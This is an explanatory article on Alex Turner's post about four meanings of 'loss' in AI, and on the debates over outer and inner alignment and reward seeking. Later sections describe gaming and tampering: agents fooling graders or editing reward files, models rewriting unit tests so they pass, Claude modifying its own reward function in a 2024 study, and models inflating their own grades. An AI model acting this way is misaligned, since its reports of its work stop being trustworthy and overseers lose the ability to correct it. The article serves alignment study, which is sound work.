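# Alex Turner's "Four usages of 'loss' in AI" and the argument over careful wording in AI alignment

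## What a loss function is, on paper and in the computer

"Four usages of 'loss' in AI" is a short post that Alex Turner, a researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, published on the forum LessWrong on 2 October 2022. Turner works on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. A loss function is a rule that scores a model's output during training, where lower is better, and most modern AI systems owe their abilities to one. Turner's complaint was that people use the phrase for four different things and that the differences matter. The post separates them and makes a recommendation about each:

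1. Physical loss is the loss computations that a real computer carries out during training, as in "The loss function updated my network." Turner would keep this usage.
2. Mathematical loss is the idealized function on paper, about which people can prove theorems. Turner would keep this one too.
3. In the third usage, a loss function "represents" a goal or is "aligned with" it, the goal being, say, to write good novels. Turner would drop this and have people say directly how they want the AI to think, and why they expect a given loss function to produce that thinking.
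4. In the fourth, an agent "wants" to minimize its loss. Turner accepts this as shorthand if the speaker specifies what the agent wants, since a low number in a computer's memory and a perfect record of predictions are different things to want.

Turner wrote about loss but added that the same lessons apply to reward, the number a reinforcement learning algorithm uses to make some actions more likely and others less likely. The arguments are mostly about the third and fourth usages, but they are hard to follow without the first two, which cover what training does.

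### Training by gradient descent

The word "loss" comes from statistics. Campolo's *Loss* (2025) traces it to 1939, when Abraham Wald used it for the money an error costs in industrial production. In machine learning, the loss is just a number that the training program uses to adjust the model.

A language model reads some text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The usual loss function for a language model is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01, about 1.39 when it is 0.25, about 0.69 when it is 0.5,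 and zero when it is 1.

Gradient descent then improves the model in small steps. For each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters), the program uses calculus to compute the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, takes another batch of text, and repeats.

For cross-entropy, one can do the first part of the arithmetic by hand. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the gradient with respect to the logits as q − p, where q is the model's probabilities and p is the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the vocabulary has only four tokens, each with a logit of 0 and so a probability of 0.25, the gradient is −0.75 for the correct token and +0.25 for each wrong one. Subtracting this gradient from the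 logits once, with a step size of 1, raises the correct token's probability from 0.25 to about 0.48 and lowers its loss from 1.39 to about 0.74. In a real network the program cannot change the logits directly, so it works backwards through the layers and changes the weights that produced them.

This procedure doesn't require the model to contain a representation of the loss. The scoring happens outside the model, after it has produced its output, and affects the model only by changing its weights. In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, the programmer and blogger Zack M. Davis (2024) illustrated this with one of the simplest models, a straight line fitted to points by minimizing squared error. The resulting line is, as Davis put it, "just a line" and contains no representation of squared error.

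"Need not" is weaker than "cannot", though. In the comments under Davis's post, the essayist Gwern objected that a large enough model may well represent loss functions, and that doing so would be useful. Language models already write working code for reward functions, so something inside them must correspond to the idea. This is a fair correction to anyone who takes the line as proof about all models, but gradient descent works the same way whether or not the model has any notion of what a loss is.

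### Where the ideal function and the computation part

Turner's example of mathematical loss is a pair, (D, ℓ). D is an idealized version of MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, in which each image is a 28-by-28 grid of real numbers with its correct label attached. ℓ is the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities for the possible labels and the true label. The pair exists on paper, where real numbers can have infinitely many digits and computing time doesn't matter.

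The example of physical loss is the line of code `loss_fn = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss()`, or more exactly, the computations it produces. The line creates an object from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. According to PyTorch's documentation, this object computes the cross-entropy between raw logits and a target. During training, the computer runs that calculation repeatedly, and each run stores a number in memory.

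The loss in memory usually agrees with the loss on paper to several decimal places, and treating them as the same number usually does little harm. But they can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0 to the right class and 1000 to the wrong one. On paper the loss is ln(1 + e^1000), which is 1000 to any practical precision. A program that applies the softmax formula as written must first compute e^1000, but e^x overflows once x passes about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 709 in 64-bit. So the program stores infinity, divides 1 by it, gets 0, takes the logarithm of 0, and returns an infinite loss.

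The remedy is to subtract the largest score from every score first. This doesn't change the result on paper, but it prevents overflow in the computer. The scores become −1000 and 0, and the computed answer is 1000. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, analysed the rounding errors and concluded that the shifted formulas are about as accurate as the unshifted ones. All the standard libraries now use the shift, so Turner's line of PyTorch would handle this case correctly.

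The loss a program computes can differ from the loss defined on paper. Barron and colleagues give an example with three classes that score 9, −9 and −9, where the first is correct. The model is right and very confident, and the ideal loss is about 0.00000003. To compute it, the program has to add a number of that size to 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum to exactly 1. The standard functions in JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, therefore return a loss of zero, and a gradient of zero for the correct class. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey, Mediano and colleagues (2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse. They showed that the missing gradients are enough to prevent grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorized its training examples.

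The rounding can also disrupt training. When the gradient for the correct class vanishes, those for the wrong classes remain, and common training algorithms can turn that imbalance into a sudden large step. Barron and colleagues trained networks to compute a² + b² modulo 97, and two implementations of the same mathematical loss produced very different networks. With the standard cross-entropy code, one such step dropped accuracy on unseen examples from 61% to 23%. With repaired code, training continued smoothly and reached 85%.

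The repaired softmax can still fail. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, tested a PyTorch translation of it on random inputs and found that scores of 10^308 and −10^308 make its gradients "not a number", where ordinary PyTorch gives zeros. Maaz's fix replaces one expression in the code with another that equals it on paper.

These edge cases are not why Turner wrote the post, but they show why it is worth having two terms. The physical loss trains the network, so a theorem about the mathematical loss applies to that network only as far as the two losses agree.

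### Reward as a multiplier

In reinforcement learning there is usually no correct answer to compare against. The system acts, and the algorithm receives a reward for what it did. The trained function that maps situations to actions is the policy. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters directly, in proportion to how well sampled actions scored. One of the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, uses this update:

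Δθ = αR∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size and R for the reward. π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable.

In a simple example, a policy chooses between two actions, and a single logit θ sets the probability of the first to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, each action has probability 0.5. If the policy chooses the first action, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α = R = 1, one update raises θ by 0.5 and the action's probability to about 0.62. A reward of 2 would raise the probability to about 0.73, a reward of −1 would lower it to about 0.38, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 0.5.

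In this formula, R only scales the step, so it determines how much, and in which direction, training changes the policy. The policy's input is s, and it never receives the reward unless the designers put it into s. So the reward does not reach the policy as an instruction to get more reward. Turner's earlier essay "Reward is not the optimization target" starts from this point.

The formula also shows why Turner could treat loss and reward together. If R is fixed at 1 and the "action" is always the correct next token, the REINFORCE update becomes ordinary gradient descent on cross-entropy.

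### Does a loss function include its data?

Turner's list leaves open whether "loss function" includes the dataset. The MNIST example uses separate symbols for the dataset D and the scoring rule ℓ, but many people use "loss function" to mean both together.

The same scoring rule can give opposite results on different data. Fitting a line through the origin, y = wx, to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) with squared error gives a total error of 5(w − 2)², so the best slope is 2. Negating the labels changes the points to (1, −2) and (2, −4) and the total error to 5(w + 2)², so the best slope is −2. The two fits used the same loss function if the term means only the scoring rule, but different loss functions if it also includes the data.

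Teaching materials differ on whether the loss depends on a dataset. University of Cambridge lecture notes define a loss function as L(true label, prediction), with no dataset in it. Fleuret is stricter in *Loss and risk*, giving the average loss over a dataset its own name, the empirical risk. But in EPFL's *Supervised learning as loss minimization*, a teaching page with an interactive graph, students move the two parameters of a line and watch "the loss", which is the mean squared error over twenty fixed training points.

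In 2024 this turned into a dispute under Davis's post, which criticized a passage from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky had written that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that function that the AI keeps pursuing in new circumstances. Davis agreed with the literal claim but asked why anyone would want such a thing, or what it would mean, and saw a "confusion about loss functions" in the passage. Davis asked "Mean squared error of what?", arguing that a loss function implies nothing apart from its training data.

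A reader replied in the comments that this was "a mere difference in terminology". On this reading, Yudkowsky's loss function is Davis's loss function "curried with the training data". Currying, in programming, means giving a function some of its inputs now and the rest later. In the example from *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, `plus(2, 3)` is 5, while `plus(2)` is a new function that takes the second number. Some software builds loss functions this way. Those in Racket's *Loss Functions*, the manual of a small machine learning library, take the model first, then the data, then the parameters. The function they return once given the data is called an "objective" function rather than a loss function.

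The same reader pointed out that currying answers Davis's question about why anyone would want the loss inside the model. A loss with its data filled in can hold many examples of outcomes that people rated good or bad, and a model that had absorbed those examples might well be safer. Nobody needs a network to represent the general idea of squared error. Another commenter agreed more bluntly, saying that people who discuss alignment mean "the loss on a particular task", not an abstract formula.

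The terminological reply seems right about what Yudkowsky meant. Davis still has a point about the phrase, since a reader used to textbooks could easily take it to mean the rule without any data, which contains nothing that anyone could pursue. Turner's four senses would not have prevented the misunderstanding, because the rule alone and the rule with its data both count as mathematical loss. Physical loss does not have this problem, because every loss computation a computer performs runs on some particular example.

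Alignment researchers use "outer alignment" to mean that a loss or reward function matches what its designers intend, and "inner alignment" to mean that a trained system's own goal matches the loss or reward function used to train it. A trained system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own is called a "mesa-optimizer". The researcher Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta" and refers to optimization that happens one level below the training process.

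## Can a loss function be aligned with a goal?

The definition of outer alignment relies on the usage that Turner wanted to drop, in which a loss function is "aligned with" a goal. Turner's example is someone who announces a loss function that is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. What should a listener then expect to be true? Turner offered three possibilities, without naming them:

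1. The cheat-proof reading: an agent can reach a low physical loss only by actually writing a good novel.
2. The on-paper reading: in some mathematical idealization, the loss reaches its minimum only when the agent outputs text that belongs in a good novel.
3. The training reading: training on this loss, with a particular setup, produces a language model that people can easily prompt to write good novels.

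A loss function can pass one of these tests and fail another, so two people who agree that a loss is "aligned" may expect different things from it.

### Some ways to score a novel

Suppose a panel of critics reads whatever the system writes and types a loss into a file, from 0 for a superb novel to 1 for a hopeless one. If only good novels get a 0, this loss function could be ideal on paper. But a system that can edit the file can store a 0 without writing anything. The loss function is then not aligned with the goal under the cheat-proof reading, though it still is under the on-paper reading, because the idealized function doesn't include the file.

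In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) argued that this problem is general. Any scoring procedure runs in the physical world, so an agent that searches for the highest score and has enough options will do better by changing the machinery that computes it. Penalties for tampering may not prevent this. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps. A tampering agent might lose 50 points per step for ten steps, then take control and give itself 10 points per step for the other 990. It would finish with 9,400 points, against 1,000 for the honest agent. A cap on the score would weaken the argument, since an honest agent already at the cap has nothing to gain by tampering. But the cheat-proof reading would still fail if there were any way to get the low loss without the novel.

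Tampering matters less in some kinds of training. A commenter on Turner's original post pointed out that the physical scorer is most relevant when the loss depends on what happens after an action. If a system learns by imitating fixed texts, gradient descent won't select for tampering with the scorer.

An incorruptible judge could replace the panel and give a reward of 1 for a good novel and 0 for anything else. This reward would satisfy both the cheat-proof and the on-paper readings, but an untrained model that picks tokens at random would never earn the 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100,000, there are about 10^469,897 possible texts. Even if 10^100,000 of them were good novels, the chance of hitting one would be 10^−369,897. Under REINFORCE, a reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, so the model would learn nothing. The same judge might work well on a model that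 already writes decent fiction. The training reading therefore applies to a loss function together with a starting model, a dataset and an algorithm.

A commenter proposed a practical compromise in which people score novels, a second network learns to predict their scores, and the novel-writing network is trained against those predictions. This technique is called reward modelling, and it supplies the missing gradient. But the text with the best predicted score may be something strange that no reader would enjoy. In that case, the compromise helps with the training reading but fails the on-paper one.

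Next-token prediction is a more extreme case. A model can get a low loss without writing a novel, since it only has to predict existing text, most of which isn't good fiction. The loss can even penalize good writing. Suppose that at some point in a story, half the books in the training data continue well with one token and half continue badly with another. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives the good continuation 0.99 and the bad one 0.01 has a higher average loss, 2.31, even though it would write the better story. Yet large language models begin with this kind of training, and people often prompt them for fiction. This loss function probably comes closer than any other to satisfying the training reading, but it fails the other two.

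### What to look for in the code and the network

Turner argues that a loss function only supplies numbers that change the network, while a goal is part of how a trained agent makes decisions. So a loss function is not itself a goal. The claim that it "represents" one has several interpretations, which lead to different predictions about what the trained system will do in new situations. Turner would stop calling loss functions "aligned" because listeners can't tell from the word which interpretation the speaker means.

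Turner's test is to imagine someone reporting that they have found an aligned loss function and "inner-aligned" an agent to it. Turner then asks what one should expect to see in the code for the loss, and what one should expect to find inside the agent with powerful interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network is computing). In the novel example, the report would not answer either question. The code might be an elaborate scorer with defences against tampering, or it might be one line of PyTorch. The agent might contain plans for lowering a number, or something more like a writer's concern for plot and character.

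So "aligned" does badly on the test. That doesn't quite justify Turner's recommendation to drop the phrase, because people can keep an ambiguous phrase and specify what they mean by it. Turner allows this for agents that "want" low loss, and the three readings look like the sort of specification needed. The case for dropping the phrase must be that it leads people to look for the wrong thing, which Turner went on to argue in December.

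### Training goals and training rationales

In the post, Turner quotes a definition of outer and inner alignment and asks what it could mean for a loss function to be "aligned" with the intended goal. In his December essay, he quotes more of the passage and presents it as the original definition. The terms come from a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors.

Turner's suggested replacement, the "training story", also comes from Hubinger. It consists of a training goal, which is a mechanistic description of the model developers hope to get, and a training rationale, which explains why they think training will produce that model rather than another. Hubinger later used this framework to restate outer alignment as the problem of finding a loss function such that a model that optimizes for it would be desirable, and inner alignment as the problem of finding a training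 rationale that results in such a model. These definitions cover only one kind of training story. Hubinger said it was "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" to assume that developers should first look for an aligned loss function and then train a model to optimize it.

For the novelist, a training goal might be a model that works out characters and plot, revises passages that would bore a reader, and gives no thought to the critics' scores. The rationale might be that pretraining on fiction supplies the knowledge, that rewards for good scenes strengthen the habits that produced them, and that the model never learns how the panel works. This rationale could easily be wrong, but someone who disagrees can point to the faulty part. For example, the model might work out the panel's tastes from the rewards alone.

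The replacement, a "mechanistic" training goal, is also imprecise in practice, because nobody can yet describe a good novelist at the level of a network's computations. People instead describe a mind in ordinary terms, and "cares about plot" can be nearly as vague as "aligned". Turner conceded in December that a precise theory of how training produces such traits probably won't arrive in time.

The older terms are still in use, but their meanings remain unsettled. In a 2024 lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, Knox told students that precise definitions couldn't be found and supplied some. One of Knox's examples of a misaligned reward function gives an agent on a grid 0 for each step towards its goal and −1 for any other step. This reward favours exactly the right behaviour in that grid, but it goes wrong if someone moves the goal or if the designer was mistaken about which steps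 lead there. So a reward function can count as aligned under the training reading and still be taught as an example of misalignment.

### Why Turner thinks the split makes the problem harder

The December essay criticizes a strategy that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described on AXRP, though Turner didn't claim it was Christiano's favourite. Under this strategy, developers first find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that pursues only that objective. Turner argued that both steps are extremely hard and that neither is necessary.

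Finding the objective is hard because the system will be trying to score well on it. Turner's example is an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. If its goal is a high estimate from a grader of how many diamonds a plan will produce, rather than diamonds themselves, it will prefer any plan that fools the grader into a higher estimate. Turner was 95% confident that objectives of this kind will have flaws of this sort for a superintelligent agent to find. The developers would then need a grader good enough to withstand their own system's attempts to fool it.

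Turner thinks it is hard to get a system to care only about the objective, because nobody has ever seen it happen. People have reward circuitry, but they don't simply pursue whatever activates it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is acting on values that past rewards helped form, not seeking more reward. Turner concluded that human values are failures of inner alignment, and that insisting on solving inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values.

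Turner suggests thinking of loss as a chisel instead, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. That treat doesn't represent the trainer's goal, but it helps to produce the behaviour the trainer wants.

Turner acknowledged that the human evidence is thin, estimating its weight at about one bit, enough to move someone from even odds to two to one. Turner also accepted that in chess it is fine to reward winning and let training work out the rest. The conclusion also depends on the definition of outer alignment. Hubinger privately gave Turner a looser one, under which the aim is a model with the goal that the reward "describes". Turner applied it to an agent that collects gold coins in mazes while a person watches and presses a reward button. The agent could in principle fool the watcher,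 but that doesn't matter if training has already given it a stable interest in gold coins. Turner objected much less to this definition.

The claim about two extremely hard problems therefore applies best to the strict strategy, which requires an objective that is safe for a powerful system to maximize. Dropping that strategy doesn't necessarily make the remaining problem easier. A reader who reviewed the essay agreed that loss functions don't directly determine what an AI will pursue, but thought this left developers with even less control than they had supposed. That reply seems fair, because by Turner's own account the bottleneck is predicting how training signals turn into motives, and a trainer who has given up on the perfect objective still has to do that.

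### Tic-tac-toe and the "type error"

Turner went further in another LessWrong thread, writing that it "seems like a type error" to talk of a reward function capturing what someone wants. In programming, a type error is using one kind of thing where another kind belongs, such as dividing a number by a word. Turner asked for a concrete example of a reward function that does capture what someone wants.

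A commenter offered tic-tac-toe as an example. The reward is +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins, and 0 for a draw or any other turn. The designer wants X to win in as few turns as possible. Turner accepted this for a game on paper but asked for an example from the real world. The commenter asked why tic-tac-toe played in the real world wouldn't qualify.

Turner answered with Hubinger's definition, under which an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. The reward for real tic-tac-toe fails this definition because an optimal model could repeatedly set its own reward to +1, or show itself a picture of a won game. Another could play perfectly in training and do something terrible afterwards. By this standard, aligning tic-tac-toe programs is an unsolved problem, but in practice training on this reward produces programs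 that just play the game well. Turner took this as a sign that the standard measures the wrong thing.

It is an effective reply to that definition, but "type error" still looks too strong. The proposed reward doesn't match the designer's stated wish, because a win on X's fifth move earns the same +1 as a win on X's third. The usual fix is to add a discount factor, which makes later rewards worth less. At 0.9 per move, the quick win is worth about 0.73 and the slow one about 0.59. So "this reward captures what I want" was false as the commenter stated it, but it wasn't meaningless, since a small change to the reward makes it true, at least on paper.

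The content of a reward function also affects what a system learns. *Response to Blake Richards*, a post about an interview with the neuroscientist, gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. With one reward function it learns chess, and with another it would learn suicide chess, in which the winner is the player who loses all their pieces. Turner can describe this without the disputed phrase by saying that different rewards reinforce different play, but the phrase "a reward function for suicide chess" is unlikely to confuse anyone.

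### Which objections survive in Turner's wording

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended the outer/inner distinction in the comments on the original post. Suppose a programmer writes a reward function hoping for an AI that tries to do X, but gets one that tries to do something else. If the reward depends only on outward behaviour, Byrnes saw two ways this could happen. He called it a failure of outer alignment if the AI was rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and a failure of inner alignment if it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. Byrnes argued that when the wrong behaviour is rarely or never rewarded, it makes sense to say that the reward function represents the programmer's intention, or does so as well as any reward based only on behaviour could.

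Turner replied that "outer alignment failure" always needs clarifying, and that people still carry over its old associations afterward. Turner thought it better to say "bad action rewarded", or to list the situations in which the reward goes wrong. For the other failure, Turner suggested "undesired inner cognition reinforced when superficially good action performed", but admitted that it needed a more compact phrase.

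This translation fully preserves Byrnes's distinction, but not the further claim that replacing an accurate reward with one that sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour would only make things worse. The dog trainer's first treats reward behaviour that isn't the goal, and they help. The phrase "represents the designer's intention" makes it easy to miss the option of using such rewards, and "bad action rewarded" may too, unless the speaker remembers that rewarding an action can be useful early in training and wrong later.

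Byrnes still uses the terms, but warns that some of them have conflicting definitions. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) equates outer misalignment with specification gaming, as when an AI earns points for passing unit tests by replacing the tests with code that always returns "True". Byrnes defines inner misalignment for a particular design, in which the AI judges its plans by a learned estimate of future reward. The estimate can be wrong about a plan unlike anything in training, and if that plan is to edit the reward function, correcting the estimate afterwards is too late. These definitions are clear enough that Turner's complaint about vagueness no longer applies, though readers have to know which definitions are in use.

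A commenter from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, raised a different objection. The commenter wrote that it is often useful to ask whether a policy that behaves badly will get a high loss. If it will, gradient descent should correct the behaviour given enough time, and the remaining worries are that the optimization gets stuck or that something catastrophic happens first. At first sight, a policy selected for low loss across many training environments should also get a low loss in others. The commenter's question hardly needs rewording, since "does bad behaviour get a high loss?" and "bad action rewarded" mean about the same thing.

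The commenter's other point is harder to answer. The commenter argued that if thinking about how each training step shapes a model is a better approach, it should give better predictions about existing systems such as language models, or at least useful additional ones. The approach to beat was a rule of thumb for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is to assume that it knows certain facts and has certain reasoning abilities, then ask what the best next-token prediction would be, given those abilities and the text it trained on.

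That rule is stronger than the view Turner was attacking. The December essay quotes Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope, who observed that people can easily prompt GPT-3 to pick out hard examples for its own future training. A model that wanted to minimize its prediction error would presumably pick easy ones. Pope's observation is evidence against saying that GPT-3 "wants" low loss, but it fits the rule of thumb, because the most likely continuation of a request for hard examples is a list of hard examples. The rule predicts behaviour from the loss function without attributing any desire to the model, and it needs only the mathematical loss, which Turner wanted to keep. Turner accepted a similar challenge in December, writing that there would be grounds for more pessimism about the chisel view if it produced no experimentally confirmed insights in a year or so.

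Another commenter agreed with nearly everything in the post but defended having words for things nobody understands yet. The commenter found "alignment" useful because it reminds people of the confusing part of the problem while they clear up the rest. Turner agreed that people should say when they are confused, and suggested adding "assuming I've formulated the problem correctly at all". The defence works well for "alignment", which leaves open what the solution will look like, but less well for "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", because using them as placeholders already assumes that the problem divides at the loss function.

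## Can a trained system want low loss or high reward?

The division between outer and inner alignment assumes that a trained system could take the loss function as its own goal. Turner's fourth usage, in which an agent "wants" to minimize its loss, makes the same assumption.

An agent that wants low loss might want a low number in the loss register, the place in memory where the computer stores the loss. Or it might want its predictions to match the labels, and weigh its mistakes the way the loss function does. Suppose this second kind of agent can give the correct answers to two questions probabilities of either 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.2. The second pair has a higher average, but its total cross-entropy is 1.71, against 1.39 for the first, so the agent would choose the first. An agent that only cares about the register has no reason to answer either question if it can store a zero there.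 Nobody could tell the two agents apart in training unless the agents were able to change the register.

### Which number is the reward?

The same ambiguity affects reward. Leo Gao (2022), in *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, argued that it is unclear what "caring about reward" would mean for an agent whose own computer is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent could get a high number by doing the task, rewriting the reward function, overwriting the register that holds the output, or making a particular transistor misfire. Each of these goals concerns a particular fact about the world, and no one of those facts is *the* reward.

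Which fact the agent pursues can matter a lot. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) considers an AI that wants to increase the reward number in the log files. If it edits the logs but not the reward that the training algorithm uses, training doesn't reinforce the edit.

Gao's argument shows that the phrase is ambiguous, not that no agent could fit it. "Wants money" is ambiguous too, since a person may want banknotes, a bank balance or the things money buys, but it is still a useful description. Gao also did not think the argument ruled out wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The highest-scoring policies tamper with that signal, so a powerful enough training algorithm should tend to find them. A commenter replied that training can only reinforce what a system has tried. Gao answered that this assumes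 a weak algorithm that makes small changes to the current policy, whereas a stronger one could plan which policies to test.

### Turner's 2022 prediction

Turner had already argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022) that training doesn't usually produce agents that seek reward. Turner predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. Turner also distinguished reward from a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are. Reward instead changes the agent, like the chisel in Turner's later essay. In the forum version, Turner concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all". The version now on Turner's website makes the milder claim that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained AI's values.

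The prediction is about what Turner calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the essay's example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. Each press reinforces the computations the AI was running at the time, which were probably about trash. Later, the AI works out that the button causes these updates. Turner asked why it would then seize the button. Nothing has reinforced thoughts about the button, and pressing it would turn the AI into something that presses buttons instead of collecting trash. An AI that cares about collecting trash should avoid that, much as someone who loves their dog might refuse a drug that would make them stop loving it.

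Turner argued that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who care about that above all. Turner also pointed out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

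This is right as long as reward and what accompanies it always occur together, but in practice they often don't. Suppose 5 out of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that always writes correct code is rewarded on 95 tasks, and one that writes whatever the tests accept is rewarded on all 100. Training on varied tasks can also favour reward-seeking, because what accompanies reward changes from a goal square in a maze to good verse in a sonnet, while reward is common to both. Turner noted in 2022 that broad training might reinforce reward-focused thinking on many tasks at once but each task-specific habit only narrowly. Turner answered that caring about reward is still only one of the motives that could produce the rewarded behaviour.

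### Gwern's two-armed bandit

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method adjusts behaviour without building a model of the world to plan with. Gwern objected that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can train a network that does its own planning.

Gwern's example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers where only the left one gives a reward. The REINFORCE algorithm trains a simple network, with no input and no memory, to choose left. If the reward moves to the other lever after training ends, the network keeps choosing left. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, and it can be trained with the history of its rewards as input. When the reward moves, this network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its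 weights are frozen.

A number like five could come from Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the starting odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 500. Each failure is four times as likely if there has been a swap, so it multiplies those odds by 4. After four failures they are about 0.5 to 1, and after five about 2 to 1, so the network should switch. It can learn this only if the better lever varied during training.

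The recurrent network pursues reward in the sense that it uses the rewards it observes to get more reward. This refutes the idea that REINFORCE can't produce such a system. But it doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because getting reward is the whole task, so the two never conflict. Gwern also noted that the trained network could be replaced by a single line of code that repeats the last action if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches, and few people would say that such code wants anything.

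In a separate exchange, Turner said that the essay's analysis covered only the model-free case but that its lesson applied more broadly. He made an exception for systems that get most of their power from explicitly searching for high reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would count as one, but in his view AlphaZero as a whole would not. Another commenter thought AlphaZero should count too, since it looks ahead for the moves most likely to win, and winning earns the reward.

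Turner concedes much of Gwern's point by allowing this exception. If a search for reward can arise inside a trained network, knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to rule it out, and someone has to examine the trained system.

### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimization target after all. In a December 2025 essay, Turner answered that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. Reward optimization means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. Turner thought almost all the observed cases were specification gaming, and the 2022 essay was not about specification gaming.

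Turner did withdraw one argument from his 2022 essay. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after forming other values, too late for reward to become its main goal. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so it may have thoughts about reward from the beginning, and training can reinforce them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward.

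Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer, and published conditions for being proved wrong. A published result would have to show a trained system that meets all three:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
2. It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
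3. It tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward, instead of just finding an unintended way to complete the task.

A companion forecast is about whether reinforcement learning alone produces the behaviour. A researcher might test this on a model trained without any text about AI.

Turner's main experimental evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to nudge Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. Even ten times as many cases would be only about 0.24%. But the result is about models from 2024, and AI companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. It also covers only tampering, and Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental evidence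 about models that choose ordinary actions because they bring reward.

Evidence that a trained system wants reward is hard to get because different motives can produce the same behaviour. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training data, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

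A model can even learn to tamper with its reward without thinking about reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) is about models whose own grades determine their rewards. Suppose such a model is equally likely to give itself full marks, for a reward of 1, or an honest grade, for a reward of 0.4. With one logit and a step size of 1, the average REINFORCE update raises the logit for full marks by 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15. Repeated updates will teach the model to inflate its grades even if it has no concept of reward. Under Turner's definition, it could still count as a reward optimizer, because the definition depends on an agent's choices and doesn't require the agent to represent reward.

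### Does the distinction matter for safety?

Some readers accepted Turner's distinction but doubted that it made the models any safer. One commenter thought that OpenAI's o3 "wants" to solve the task in some weak sense, because it will try strange things that training never specifically rewarded. For o3, solving the task can include tampering with the testing code, so its goal is closer to the reward than to what the user intended. The commenter doubted that o3 would seize its reward signal if it could, but thought a stronger version of this tendency could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a model that would.

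Another commenter asked what people should do differently if an AI turned out to be a "true" reward optimizer, given that there may be no reward signal to overwrite once the AI is in use. A third replied that inner alignment in the traditional sense would no longer be the problem, and that protecting the reward function would matter more. This commenter also guessed that the first human-level AIs will still receive rewards while in use, because they will keep learning. That seems a good reason to keep the distinction, but not a reason to worry less about specification gaming.

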